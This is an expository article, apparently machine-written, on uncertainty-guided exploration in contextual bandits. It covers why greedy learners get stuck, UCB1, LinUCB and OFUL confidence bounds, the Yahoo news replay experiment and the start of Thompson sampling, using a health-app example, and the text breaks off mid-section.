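# Uncertainty-Aware Exploration in Contextual Bandits and Its Role in Deployed Decision Systems

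## Contextual bandits and why acting on the best guess fails

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated decisions in which a learner sees a situation, picks one of several actions, and observes the outcome of that action only. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines learns about each one only by playing it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the problem back to the design of medical trials in the 1930s and lists news sites, advertising and online shopping among its modern applications. "Contextual" means that the learner gets some information about each case before choosing, which matters because the best headline for one reader may be a poor one for another.

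A health app will serve as the running example. Lei (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, cast the tailoring of such apps to the user's needs of the moment as a contextual bandit. Suppose the app can either send a prompt to take a walk or stay silent. Several times a day it goes through one round:

1. The app reads the context $x_t$: the time of day, the steps so far, whether the user is at home.
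2. It picks an action $a_t$: prompt or silence.
3. It records a reward $r_t$, say 1 if the user walks within half an hour and 0 otherwise.

If the app sent a prompt and the user walked, the user might have walked anyway. The app cannot observe what would have happened in that half hour without the prompt. This is bandit feedback, in which the learner observes only the reward of the action it chose.

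In supervised learning, a program that learns to recognise dogs in photographs gets the right label for every photograph, whatever it guessed, so it can work out how any other guess would have fared. Slivkins gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up in the evening how all the others did, and so never needs to buy a stock merely to learn about it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a doctor who, by contrast, sees the effects of only the treatments she prescribes, so her decisions determine what data she has.

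Full reinforcement learning is harder because actions also affect which situations come later. A prompt at a bad moment might lead the user to mute the app, which would change next week's contexts. A bandit algorithm simplifies the problem by taking the sequence of contexts as given and optimizing only the immediate reward in each. If prompts gradually tire users, a bandit model of the app won't account for that harm.

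A policy is a rule that maps each context to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Write $f^*(x,a)$ for the true mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$, and $\pi^*$ for the policy that always picks the action with the highest mean. The regret after $T$ rounds is the expected reward the learner has given up against that policy:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f^*\big(x_t,\pi^*(x_t)\big)-f^*(x_t,a_t)\Big].$$

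The formula uses means, so a prompt that was the right choice on average adds no regret even if the user ignores it. The people running the app can't compute $R(T)$ because they don't know $f^*$, so it is a measure for proofs and simulations.

The growth rate of regret matters most. Regret is linear if $R(T)\ge cT$ for some constant $c>0$ and all large $T$, which means the learner keeps losing at least $c$ per round on average. It is sublinear if $R(T)/T\to 0$, which means the average loss per round shrinks to zero. For example, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ means an average loss of 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

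### Two kinds of uncertainty

A learner has reason to pick an action other than the one with the highest estimated reward only because the estimate might be wrong in a way that more data would correct. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, is called epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains in the outcome however much data the learner gathers. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Each flip narrows the plausible range for the probability of heads, but even someone who knew that probability exactly couldn't predict the next flip with certainty.

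For a reward that is either 1 or 0, with an unknown success probability $p$, the variance of the next outcome divides cleanly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

A learner has two coins. It knows that one is fair, so that coin's variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. It knows nothing about the other and treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that coin's variance is also 0.25, of which 1/6 is aleatoric and 1/12 is epistemic. The two coins have the same estimated reward and the same total uncertainty. However, the learner would learn nothing from a thousand flips of the fair coin, while a few dozen flips of the other might show that it lands heads nine times in ten.

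A learner that explores by total uncertainty can't tell these coins apart, and this hurts its performance in practice. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared two versions of a video-game-playing agent, one that favoured actions with high epistemic uncertainty and one that favoured actions with high uncertainty of both kinds. The purely epistemic version did significantly better in training and in testing. The same mechanism applies to bandits, though the size of the effect may not carry over from full reinforcement learning. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) ran bandits for 200 trials with each kind of exploration bonus (an amount added to an action's estimated reward). It notes that the two bonuses differ by a multiple of the aleatoric uncertainty, a difference that remains however much data the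 learner collects.

Noise does affect how many tries it takes to learn an action's value. If an action succeeds with probability 0.6, the standard error of its observed average is about 0.15 after ten tries and 0.05 after a hundred. Telling 0.6 from 0.5 therefore takes many tries, but a greedy learner stops trying an action as soon as its estimated value falls below another's.

### How a greedy learner gets stuck

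A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) gives pseudocode for the contextual version, which fits a model to all past rounds, picks the action with the highest prediction for the current context, adds the outcome to the data and fits the model again. This can fail badly in a bandit, although it is good practice in supervised learning. A case with one context and two actions shows why.

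Suppose action A has a known average reward of 0.5. Action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, but the learner must estimate its average from experience. (In the app, A might be sending no prompt, after years of records on how often people walk unprompted, and B might be a new prompt.) The learner tries B first, then always picks the action with the higher estimate, choosing B if they tie. It switches to A as soon as B's failures outnumber its successes, because B's observed average is then below 0.5. Playing A yields no information about B, so B's estimate stays below 0.5 and the learner never tries B again.

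How likely is this? Let $S_n$ be successes minus failures after $n$ tries of B. It is a random walk that starts at 0 and moves up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, and the learner abandons B when the walk first reaches −1. Call the probability that it ever does so $q$. Either the first step goes down, or it goes up and the walk must then descend two levels, each with probability $q$:

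$$q=0.4+0.6\,q^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The walk drifts upward, so it has a positive chance of never falling below its starting point, which rules out 1. Therefore $q=0.4/0.6=2/3$, and a learner that began with the better action leaves it for good two times in three.

Each round on A costs 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds the expected loss is

$$10{,}000\times 0.1\times\tfrac{2}{3}\approx 667$$

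units of reward. (Strictly it is a third of a unit less, because runs that get stuck spend five rounds on B first, on average.) The mean hides two very different fates: a run loses either about 1,000 units or nothing. And 40 per cent of all runs are lost on the very first try.

The logs of a stuck learner look normal because its estimate for A, 0.5, matches the reward it continues to get from A. Its estimate for B is wrong, but the learner no longer chooses B, so it collects no data that could correct the estimate.

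The same three factors appear in a general result. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, show that the linear part of greedy regret is a sum over the suboptimal actions. Each action contributes the product of the number of rounds, its gap to the best action, and the probability that the greedy rule permanently converges to it. In the example above, regret is about one unit over 20 rounds, and Zhou and colleagues use this trade-off to argue for modified greedy rules on short horizons. The plain greedy rule is hard to defend over 10,000 rounds because the linear part grows with the horizon.

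The problem doesn't depend on 0.5 and 0.6 being close. Foster and Rakhlin compare a sure reward of 1/2 with an action that succeeds with probability 3/4. If that action fails on its first try, which happens with probability 1/4, the learner never tries it again. When later runs of bad luck are included and ties go to the better action, the random-walk formula gives a total probability of 1/3 that the learner abandons the better action for good.

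A greedy learner can sometimes avoid getting stuck on an inferior action if its model infers the value of one action from the results of others. But *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that the learner still gets stuck with constant probability when the problem contains a "decoy". A decoy is an inferior action that looks best under some wrong model, where that model correctly predicts the decoy's own reward. When the learner plays the decoy, the rewards match the wrong model's predictions, so they don't lead the learner to revise the model.

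### Two simple repairs

The most direct remedy is explore-then-commit, which tries every action $N$ times and then plays the one with the highest average for all remaining rounds. In the example, only B needs testing. After 100 tries of B, the chance that its average is below 0.5 is about 1.7 per cent, so the expected loss over 10,000 rounds falls from 667 units to about 17.

That is a large improvement, but the loss still grows in proportion to $T$ as long as $N$ stays fixed. Longer testing makes a misleading sample less likely, but not impossible. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) shows that a greedy learner that tries each of two actions $k$ times at the start has regret of at least $0.5\,(1-\mu)^k\,\Delta\,(n-k)$ over $n$ rounds, where $\mu$ is the success probability of the better action and $\Delta$ is the gap between them. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear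 Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that, for any number of actions and any fixed warm-up length, the greedy learner has linear regret on some bandit problem.

So $N$ has to grow with the horizon. Slivkins works out how fast. With two actions, testing costs at most about $N$ units. Afterwards each estimate is off by at most roughly $\sqrt{\log T/N}$, so a wrong commitment costs about that much per round. Up to constants the total is

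$$N+T\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N}},$$

and the two terms balance when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$. Regret is then of the same order, which is sublinear.

Epsilon-greedy spreads the testing over time. In each round the learner picks an action uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. It can't lock itself in, because B always gets another try eventually. But if $\varepsilon$ is constant, the random choices never stop, and neither does their cost. With $K$ actions and gaps $\Delta(a)$ to the best one,

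$$R(T)\ \ge\ \varepsilon\,T\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_a\Delta(a)$$

in expectation, even if the learner has long since identified the best action. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ in the example, one round in twenty goes to A at random. That comes to at least 50 units over 10,000 rounds and at least 5,000 over a million. The regret is linear again, if with a much smaller constant than greedy play.

Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink fixes this. Foster and Rakhlin bound the regret by an estimation term that falls as $\varepsilon$ rises, plus $\varepsilon T$ for the random rounds. Balancing the two terms gives an $\varepsilon$ proportional to $T^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, and regret of order $T^{2/3}$, the same as explore-then-commit. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) tunes the rate numerically in contextual bandits by minimising an approximation of the regret expected under a prior, and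 reports better results than existing heuristics. Tuning $\varepsilon$ controls how much the learner explores, but not which contexts or actions it explores.

The main weakness of both methods is that their exploration schedule ignores the rewards observed so far, which Slivkins calls a "big flaw." Suppose we add eight more actions to the example, each of which succeeds with probability 0.1, and the learner now has to estimate A's reward as well. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, about 1,000 rounds go to random actions. About 800 of those go to the eight bad actions at a loss of 0.5 each, or 400 units in total. Explore-then-commit with 100 tries per action loses the same amount on them. Yet after 30 tries a bad action will typically show about three successes, and an action with a true success rate of 0.5 would do that poorly only about four times in a million. The remaining 70 tries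 on each bad action add almost no useful information, while only one exploratory round in five goes to comparing A with B, the only question still open. In the health app, choosing uniformly at random will also disturb users by sending some prompts at three in the morning.

A better rule must account for uncertainty about each action's value. After the greedy learner's first failure with B, B still has a one in four chance of being better than A if every success probability was equally likely at the start. With 9,999 rounds left, a few more tries would sacrifice little reward and could change every later decision. But testing an action whose mean lies somewhere between 0 and 0.3 is pointless, however uncertain its value, because no value in that range would make it preferable to A.

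The thesis is therefore that a learner should explore where uncertainty could change its choice. This is open to dispute, because under some conditions contexts vary enough that even a greedy learner succeeds without deliberate exploration. The approach also depends on the learner's uncertainty estimates being well calibrated. If the learner took a single failure as proof that B's mean was below 0.4, it would abandon B just as the greedy learner does.

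## Optimism and upper confidence bounds

For each action, an optimistic learner computes the highest mean reward that is plausible given the data, then picks the action with the highest value. This value is called an upper confidence bound, and the true mean lies below it with a stated probability. An action's bound can be high because its past rewards were high, in which case choosing it again earns reward. The bound can also be high because the learner has rarely tried the action, in which case choosing it yields data that will lower the bound if the action is poor.

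UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, is the standard version for problems without contexts. It tries every action once, and from then on picks the action with the highest index

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the action's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and $t$ is the current round. The square root is the bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner tries the action and creeps up with $\ln t$ while the learner neglects it, so the learner never drops an action for good.

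The 2 in the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of $n$ independent tries falls short of the true mean by more than $r$ with probability at most $e^{-2nr^2}$. Substituting the bonus for $r$ reduces this bound to $t^{-4}$, which is one in a hundred million at round 100. Such a cautious bound leads to extra exploration.

### The rule at work

In the earlier example, action A has a known mean of 0.5, and action B succeeds with probability 0.6, which the learner doesn't know. A gets no bonus because its mean is known, so its index is 0.5. If B has failed all $n$ times it was tried, its average is 0 and its index is just the bonus, which is above 0.5 as long as $n<8\ln t$. At round 100 that threshold is about 37, so the learner would try B again even after 36 straight failures.

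If the failures start in round 1, the learner tries B 27 times in a row, plays A for two rounds, and returns to B in round 30 because $\ln t$ has grown. The gaps between tries of B get longer after that. By round 10,000 the learner has tried B 74 times, so if B never worked, the learner would have lost 37 units of reward by trying it.

B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so its index will almost never fall below 0.5. At round $t$, the chance of this is at most $t^{-4}$ for each possible number of tries, hence less than $t^{-3}$ in total. Summed over all rounds from the second on, this bound comes to about 0.2 rounds spent on A by mistake, or 0.02 units, compared with 667 for the greedy learner.

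That comparison favors UCB1 because the unknown action happens to be the better one. If B's success rate were 0.4 instead, its average would be near 0.4 and its index would stay above A's until $n$ exceeded $200\ln t$. UCB1 would then try B about 1,840 times in 10,000 rounds and lose 184 units, while the greedy learner would stop trying B after five tries on average and lose half a unit. The table gives approximate expected losses for both versions of the problem and adds explore-then-commit with 100 tries of B.

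| Learner | B = 0.6, 10,000 rounds | B = 0.4, 10,000 rounds | B = 0.6, a million rounds | B = 0.4, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 667 | 0.5 | 66,667 | 0.5 |
| Explore-then-commit | 17 | 37 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| UCB1 | 0.02 at most | 184 | 0.02 at most | 276 |

If both versions are equally likely, UCB1 outperforms the greedy learner at either horizon. Explore-then-commit does better than UCB1 over 10,000 rounds, but UCB1 does much better over a million because its loss grows with the logarithm of the horizon. Someone who knows the horizon is short may reasonably prefer explore-then-commit, even though it is cruder.

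### Why optimism keeps regret low

The argument for optimism uses the upper and lower confidence limits, $U_t(a)$ and $L_t(a)$, on the mean $\mu(a)$ of each action $a$, and the mean $\mu^*$ of the best action $a^*$.

1. The limits hold, so in every round each true mean lies between $L_t(a)$ and $U_t(a)$.
2. The learner picked $a_t$ because its upper limit was the highest. Therefore $U_t(a_t)\ge U_t(a^*)\ge\mu^*$.
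3. The chosen action's mean is at least $L_t(a_t)$. The loss in the round, $\mu^*-\mu(a_t)$, is therefore at most the width of the interval, $U_t(a_t)-L_t(a_t)$.
4. Widths shrink with trials. For UCB1 the width is $2\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$.

It follows that the learner can choose an action with gap $\Delta$ only while the interval is at least $\Delta$ wide, which means at most about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times. Each choice costs $\Delta$, so the action contributes at most about $8\ln T/\Delta$ to the regret. (In the example with B at 0.4, this allows four times as many tries as the estimate of $200\ln t$, because the argument has to cover a run in which B's average is too high by the whole bonus.)

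The bound becomes useless when gaps are tiny, but we can bound the regret by adding up the confidence widths instead. Since $\sum_{n=1}^{N}1/\sqrt n\le 2\sqrt N$, the total regret over $K$ actions is at most $4\sqrt{2KT\ln T}$, plus the regret from the first tries. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ grows more slowly than the $T^{2/3}$ of explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy.

Calibration justifies assuming that the confidence limits hold, and the rest of the proof follows from the selection rule and arithmetic. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, shows that the proofs for UCB1, its linear version and several relatives all combine one probabilistic condition on the confidence limits with two deterministic lemmas. One lemma gives the number of tries after which an action's interval is small compared with its gap. The other shows that if the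 learner chose the action again after that, at least one limit must have failed. The theorem doesn't cover contextual bandits in general, because the gap changes with the context. The comparison of loss with interval width still works, since it concerns a single round.

If the probability that the limits fail at any point in the run is at most $1/T$, and a failure adds at most one unit of regret in each of $T$ rounds, then failures add at most one unit to the expected regret. But this requires the stated probability to be correct. If the best action's upper limit is below its true mean, the learner may get stuck on an inferior action, as the greedy learner does. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) warns that a badly chosen confidence radius "can be catastrophic". If the limits are too wide, the argument still holds, but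 learning is slower.

Optimism uses the upper limit to choose, while methods that restrict harm rely on the lower one.

### How much exploration is unavoidable

UCB1 tries a poor action about $\ln T$ times, up to a constant factor. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no generally reliable learner can do with fewer than logarithmically many tries. "Generally reliable" means that its regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, whatever the true means are. For every inferior action $a$, such a learner satisfies

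$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb E[N_a(T)]}{\ln T}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{D(p_a,p_*)},$$

where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times it picks $a$ in $T$ rounds, and $p_a$ and $p_*$ are the reward distributions of $a$ and of the best action. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average reward from $a$ provides that it didn't come from $p_*$. For actions that succeed with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

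$$D(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The reason is that the learner must rule out the possibility that $a$ is slightly better than the action that currently looks best. If $a$ were better, $n$ tries of it would still give results as poor as those observed with probability roughly $e^{-nD}$. A learner that then abandoned $a$ would lose reward in every remaining round, so it must keep this probability down to about $1/T$, which takes $n\approx\ln T/D$ tries.

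With B at 0.4 and A at 0.5, $D$ is about 0.020, so the lower bound is about $50\ln T$ tries of B. At 10,000 rounds that would be 457 tries and a loss of 46 units, a quarter of UCB1's loss. Halving UCB1's bonus would bring its loss down to this level in the example, but would also leave much less margin for unlucky early results. Explore-then-commit loses only 37 units at this horizon. This does not contradict the theorem, because a fixed test phase has linear regret and the theorem does not cover methods with linear regret.

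*Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), which gives the standard analysis of linear rewards, also modifies UCB1 so that, with probability $1-\delta$, its regret never exceeds a constant, however long it runs. This is consistent with the logarithmic lower bound on expected regret because, in the remaining cases, regret may grow in proportion to $T$, so the expected regret can contain a term $\delta T$. Setting $\delta=1/T$ reduces that term to a constant, but the bound then grows logarithmically with $T$.

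### Sharing what the learner knows across contexts

A learner needs a model that carries information from one context to another. If it ran a separate copy of UCB1 for each context, then with a thousand kinds of user and two actions it would have to estimate 2,000 means separately, and in most applications the same context rarely comes up twice.

The simplest such model is linear. A feature vector $x$ describes the context and the action together, and the mean reward is $x^\top\theta^*$ for an unknown vector of coefficients $\theta^*$. The learner estimates the coefficients by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ that pulls them towards zero:

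$$V=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}x_sx_s^\top,\qquad \hat\theta=V^{-1}\sum_{s<t}r_sx_s.$$

The matrix $V$ records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used it to define LinUCB, which picks the option with the highest score

$$x^\top\hat\theta+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}.$$

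If the only feature is a constant 1, then $V=\lambda+n$ and the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$, so the bonus generalizes UCB1's.

Suppose the health app can send a familiar message with features $(1,0)$ or a newer one with features $(0,1)$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\lambda=1$, $V=\mathrm{diag}(100,4)$, $\hat\theta=(0.5,0.4)$ and $\alpha=1$. The app has then sent the familiar message 99 times and the newer one three times. Their scores are

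$$0.5+\sqrt{\tfrac1{100}}=0.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4+\sqrt{\tfrac14}=0.9.$$

A greedy learner would send the familiar message, but LinUCB sends the newer one. If the reward is 0, the second entry of $V$ rises to 5 and the newer message's estimate falls to 0.32. Its score falls to 0.77, which is still the highest. LinUCB goes back to the familiar message only after four zero rewards in a row.

The same matrix lets the app score a message it has never sent. A message with features $(0.8,0.6)$ has an estimate of 0.64 and a bonus of $\sqrt{0.64/100+0.36/4}\approx0.31$, so its score is 0.95. Most of the bonus comes from the second feature, because the app has little data on it.

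LinUCB comes in two versions. The disjoint version fits separate coefficients for each action, so data about one action does not change the estimates for another. The hybrid version adds coefficients that all actions share, which helps when each action has little data of its own.

### Valid bounds for data the learner chose

The score is an upper confidence bound only if $\alpha$ is large enough. Li and colleagues give $\alpha=1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, which is about 2.4 for $\delta=0.05$. Their derivation assumes that the rewards are independent given the features. A bandit learner breaks this assumption because earlier rewards influence which features come next.

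A textbook confidence interval assumes that the number of observations is fixed in advance. Suppose a learner tries B, which has a success rate of 0.6, and tries it again only if the first try succeeds. The average is 0 with probability 0.4, 1 with probability 0.36 and 0.5 with probability 0.24, so the expected average is 0.48. This is below the true rate because a second try can lower the average after a success, but no second try follows a failure to raise it. Repeated checking makes the interval even less reliable, since an ordinary 95 per cent interval recomputed after every observation will eventually exclude the true mean with probability 1.

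Regression has the same problem, but it is harder to see. The usual formula assumes that past features are fixed and that the noise is unrelated to them. But if the app sent the same message twice in a row, the first one probably went well, so the app's choices contain information about the noise. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name Li and colleagues among several groups that overlooked this.

Their repair starts from a fact that survives adaptive choice: given everything that happened before the reward arrives, the noise $\eta_t$ in that reward has mean zero. The sum $Z_t=\sum_{s\le t}\eta_sx_s$ is therefore a martingale, a running total whose expected next value equals its present one. Let $\sigma$ bound the scale of the noise (more exactly, the noise is sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$). For any fixed vector $u$, consider

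$$M_t(u)=\exp\Big(\frac{u^\top Z_t}{\sigma}-\frac12\,u^\top\Big(\sum_{s\le t}x_sx_s^\top\Big)u\Big).$$

This quantity behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and plays games that are fair or worse. Even if the gambler chooses each bet based on earlier results, the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Markov's inequality, the wealth is above $1/\delta$ at any given time with probability at most $\delta$. The same argument applies at the first round in which the wealth passes $1/\delta$, so the probability that it ever does so is also at most $\delta$.

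The most useful $u$ depends on data that haven't arrived yet. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, an earlier version of the work, therefore average $M_t(u)$ over a normal distribution of vectors $u$, and this average has a closed form. The method is an old one. *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (2023) traces it to a paper by Darling and Robbins from 1968. With $V_t$ now including round $t$, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$,

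$$Z_t^\top V_t^{-1}Z_t\ \le\ 2\sigma^2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\det V_t}{\det \lambda I}}\right).$$

The bound is "self-normalised" because the matrix that scales $Z_t$ comes from the same data as $Z_t$. If the length of $\theta^*$ is at most $m$, the error in the predicted reward of any $x$ is then at most $\alpha_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$, with

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\det V_t}{\det \lambda I}}\right)}+\sqrt\lambda\,m.$$

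The plausible coefficient vectors form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, long in the directions where the learner has little data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this ellipsoid in their algorithm, OFUL, which selects the option and the plausible coefficient vector that together predict the highest reward. For a fixed option $x$, the highest prediction over the ellipsoid is exactly $x^\top\hat\theta+\alpha_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$, so OFUL scores options as LinUCB does, but with a value of $\alpha$ that is valid for data the learner chose.

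For the two messages, with $\delta=0.05$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $m=1$, the formula gives $\alpha=2.7$ instead of 1, and the scores become 0.77 and 1.77. The second score is a true upper limit but an uninformative one, because the reward can't exceed 1. With $\alpha=1$ the limits are informative, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they hold.

The guarantee also requires that the rewards be linear in the features and that someone supply large enough values of $\sigma$ and $m$.

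### Regret with linear rewards

The four-step argument carries over to contexts, except for the proof that the widths shrink, which must be replaced. Each choice of $x$ multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1+x^\top V^{-1}x$. In the example, sending the newer message multiplies it by 1.25, and sending the familiar one by 1.01. If the feature vectors have $d$ entries and length at most 1, the determinant can't exceed $(\lambda+T/d)^d$ after $T$ rounds, so the learner can't keep making uncertain choices forever. The squared values of $\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, each capped at 1, add up to at most $2d\ln(1+T/(\lambda d))$.

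From this Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive a bound for mean rewards between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $T$,

$$R(T)\le4\sqrt{Td\ln\Big(\lambda+\frac Td\Big)}\left(\sqrt\lambda\,m+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta+d\ln\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)}\right).$$

Up to logarithms this grows like $d\sqrt T$. The number of contexts doesn't appear in it, and neither does the number of actions.

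The bound is much more useful for understanding how losses grow than for estimating their actual size. With six features and the same constants as before, it is about 12,000 units after 10,000 rounds, although a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 could lose at most 10,000. After a million rounds, it guarantees an average loss of at most 0.18 per round.

Narrower intervals help in practice as well as in proofs. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran the optimistic rule on a two-dimensional problem for 10,000 rounds, ten times with their intervals and ten times with the wider ones of an earlier algorithm. They reported an order-of-magnitude improvement with their own intervals. Both sets of intervals were valid, so the gain came from using narrower ones.

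This result depends heavily on the linear model. Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Upper Counterfactual Confidence Bounds*, point out that with more general reward models, the regret of UCB methods often grows with the number of contexts. To avoid this, they put confidence bounds on whole policies. When a context arrives, the learner computes which action each of its earlier policies would have picked and gives a larger bonus to actions that few of them favor. With $K$ actions and a finite list $\mathcal F$ of candidate reward functions, regret grows like $\sqrt{KT\ln|\mathcal F|}$ up to logarithmic factors in $T$, however many contexts there are. The proof assumes that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution and that $\mathcal F$ contains the true reward function.

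### The Yahoo news experiment

The best-known early test of LinUCB used the Today Module, a panel on Yahoo's front page that highlighted one news article from a pool editors refreshed hourly. Li and colleagues wanted to know which learner would attract the most clicks, but running each candidate on live visitors would have been difficult, and ordinary logs contain only bandit feedback.

They solved this with random data and a method now known as replay. In May 2009, Yahoo showed a random sample of visitors articles picked uniformly at random from the pool. To test a learner, the researchers went through this log one event at a time and had the learner choose an article. If its choice matched the logged article, they kept the event and gave the learner the click result. Otherwise they skipped the event and left the learner unchanged. With $K$ articles, each event is kept with probability $1/K$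 whichever article the learner chooses, so the kept events have the same distribution as events from running the learner on live traffic. The method needs about $KT$ logged events to simulate $T$ rounds. It also assumes that visits are independent, so it can't detect any effect of today's article on whether someone comes back tomorrow.

The team reduced more than a thousand raw user attributes to six features: the degree to which the user belonged to each of five clusters, and a constant. They tuned each learner's parameter on 4.7 million events from 1 May and tested it on about 36 million events from 3 to 9 May. In the simulation, a "learning bucket" of visitors received the exploring learner's choices, and a "deployment bucket" received the article with the highest current estimate. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for randomly chosen articles. The last column shows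 the results when the learners could learn from only 1 per cent of the data.

| Learner | Learning bucket, all data | Deployment bucket, all data | Deployment bucket, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no features | 1.326 | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB, no features | 1.569 | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy, disjoint model | 1.309 | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, disjoint model | 1.647 | 1.795 | 1.382 |
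| Epsilon-greedy, hybrid model | 1.521 | 1.739 | 1.342 |
| LinUCB, hybrid model | 1.663 | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The paper's headline result is a 12.5 per cent lift in clicks, from 1.596 to 1.795, for LinUCB over an epsilon-greedy learner that ignored who the visitor was. Epsilon-greedy with the same features and disjoint model as LinUCB achieved a 10.8 per cent lift over the same baseline, so guided exploration accounts for a difference of only about 1.5 per cent between the two. When all the data were available, epsilon-greedy was very slightly ahead of the upper-confidence-bound method in the deployment bucket, both without features and in the hybrid model.

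Guided exploration made a larger difference where exploring meant losing clicks or where data were scarce. In the learning bucket, disjoint LinUCB got 26 per cent more clicks than epsilon-greedy with the same model, because it didn't explore articles that the data already showed were unpopular. With 1 per cent of the data, hybrid LinUCB was 10 per cent ahead in the deployment bucket. Each figure comes from a single run, which the researchers considered reliable because the log was large.

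The experiment supports exploration guided by uncertainty, but it doesn't test calibrated bounds, because the team tuned $\alpha$ on clicks. They note that their formula for $\alpha$ may give a "conservatively large" value, and that optimizing it may increase the total reward. On the tuning data, clicks in the learning bucket often rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased, because too little exploration missed good articles and too much wasted views. An $\alpha$ below the theoretical value can therefore be a sensible commercial choice, although tuning for low average regret makes a UCB rule fragile. The tuned score still has the form of a confidence bound, but the probability that the true click rate lies below it is no longer known.

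## Thompson sampling and the value of information

In Thompson sampling, the learner explores by drawing a random guess at the truth each round from everything it still considers plausible, then acting on that guess. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933, with clinical trials in mind. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) apply it to problems from finding shortest paths to recommending products, and discuss when it fails.

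The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown mean rewards that describes its beliefs before it has any data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior as data arrive. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner draws one complete set of mean rewards from the current posterior.
2. It picks the action that would be best if the draw were the truth.
3. It observes the reward and updates the posterior.

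In the earlier example, action A has a known mean of 0.5 and action B succeeds with an unknown probability $p$, whose true value is 0.6. Suppose the learner's prior treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the posterior is a beta distribution with density proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$. Each round, the learner draws a value of $p$ from the posterior and tries B if that value is above 0.5. After $f$ failures and no successes, the chance of trying B is $(1/2)^{f+1}$, which is 25 per cent after one failure and 6.25 per cent after three.

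The greedy learner dropped B for good after one failure, while UCB1 tried it 27 times in a row. Thompson sampling falls between the two. If B never worked, Thompson sampling would try it about 12 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 74 for UCB1.

With B at 0.6, Thompson sampling plays A in about 75 rounds on average and loses 7 or 8 units of reward however long the run lasts, while UCB1 loses almost nothing. But with B at 0.4, Thompson sampling loses under 20 units in 10,000 rounds, by a rough calculation, and UCB1 loses 184. If the two cases are equally likely, Thompson sampling loses at most about 14 units on average, explore-then-commit loses 27, and UCB1 loses 92.

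### Why the draw matches the learner's beliefs

Let $H_t$ be everything the learner has seen before round $t$, and let $a^*$ be the action that is truly best. Thompson sampling satisfies

$$P(a_t=a\mid H_t)=P(a^*=a\mid H_t).$$

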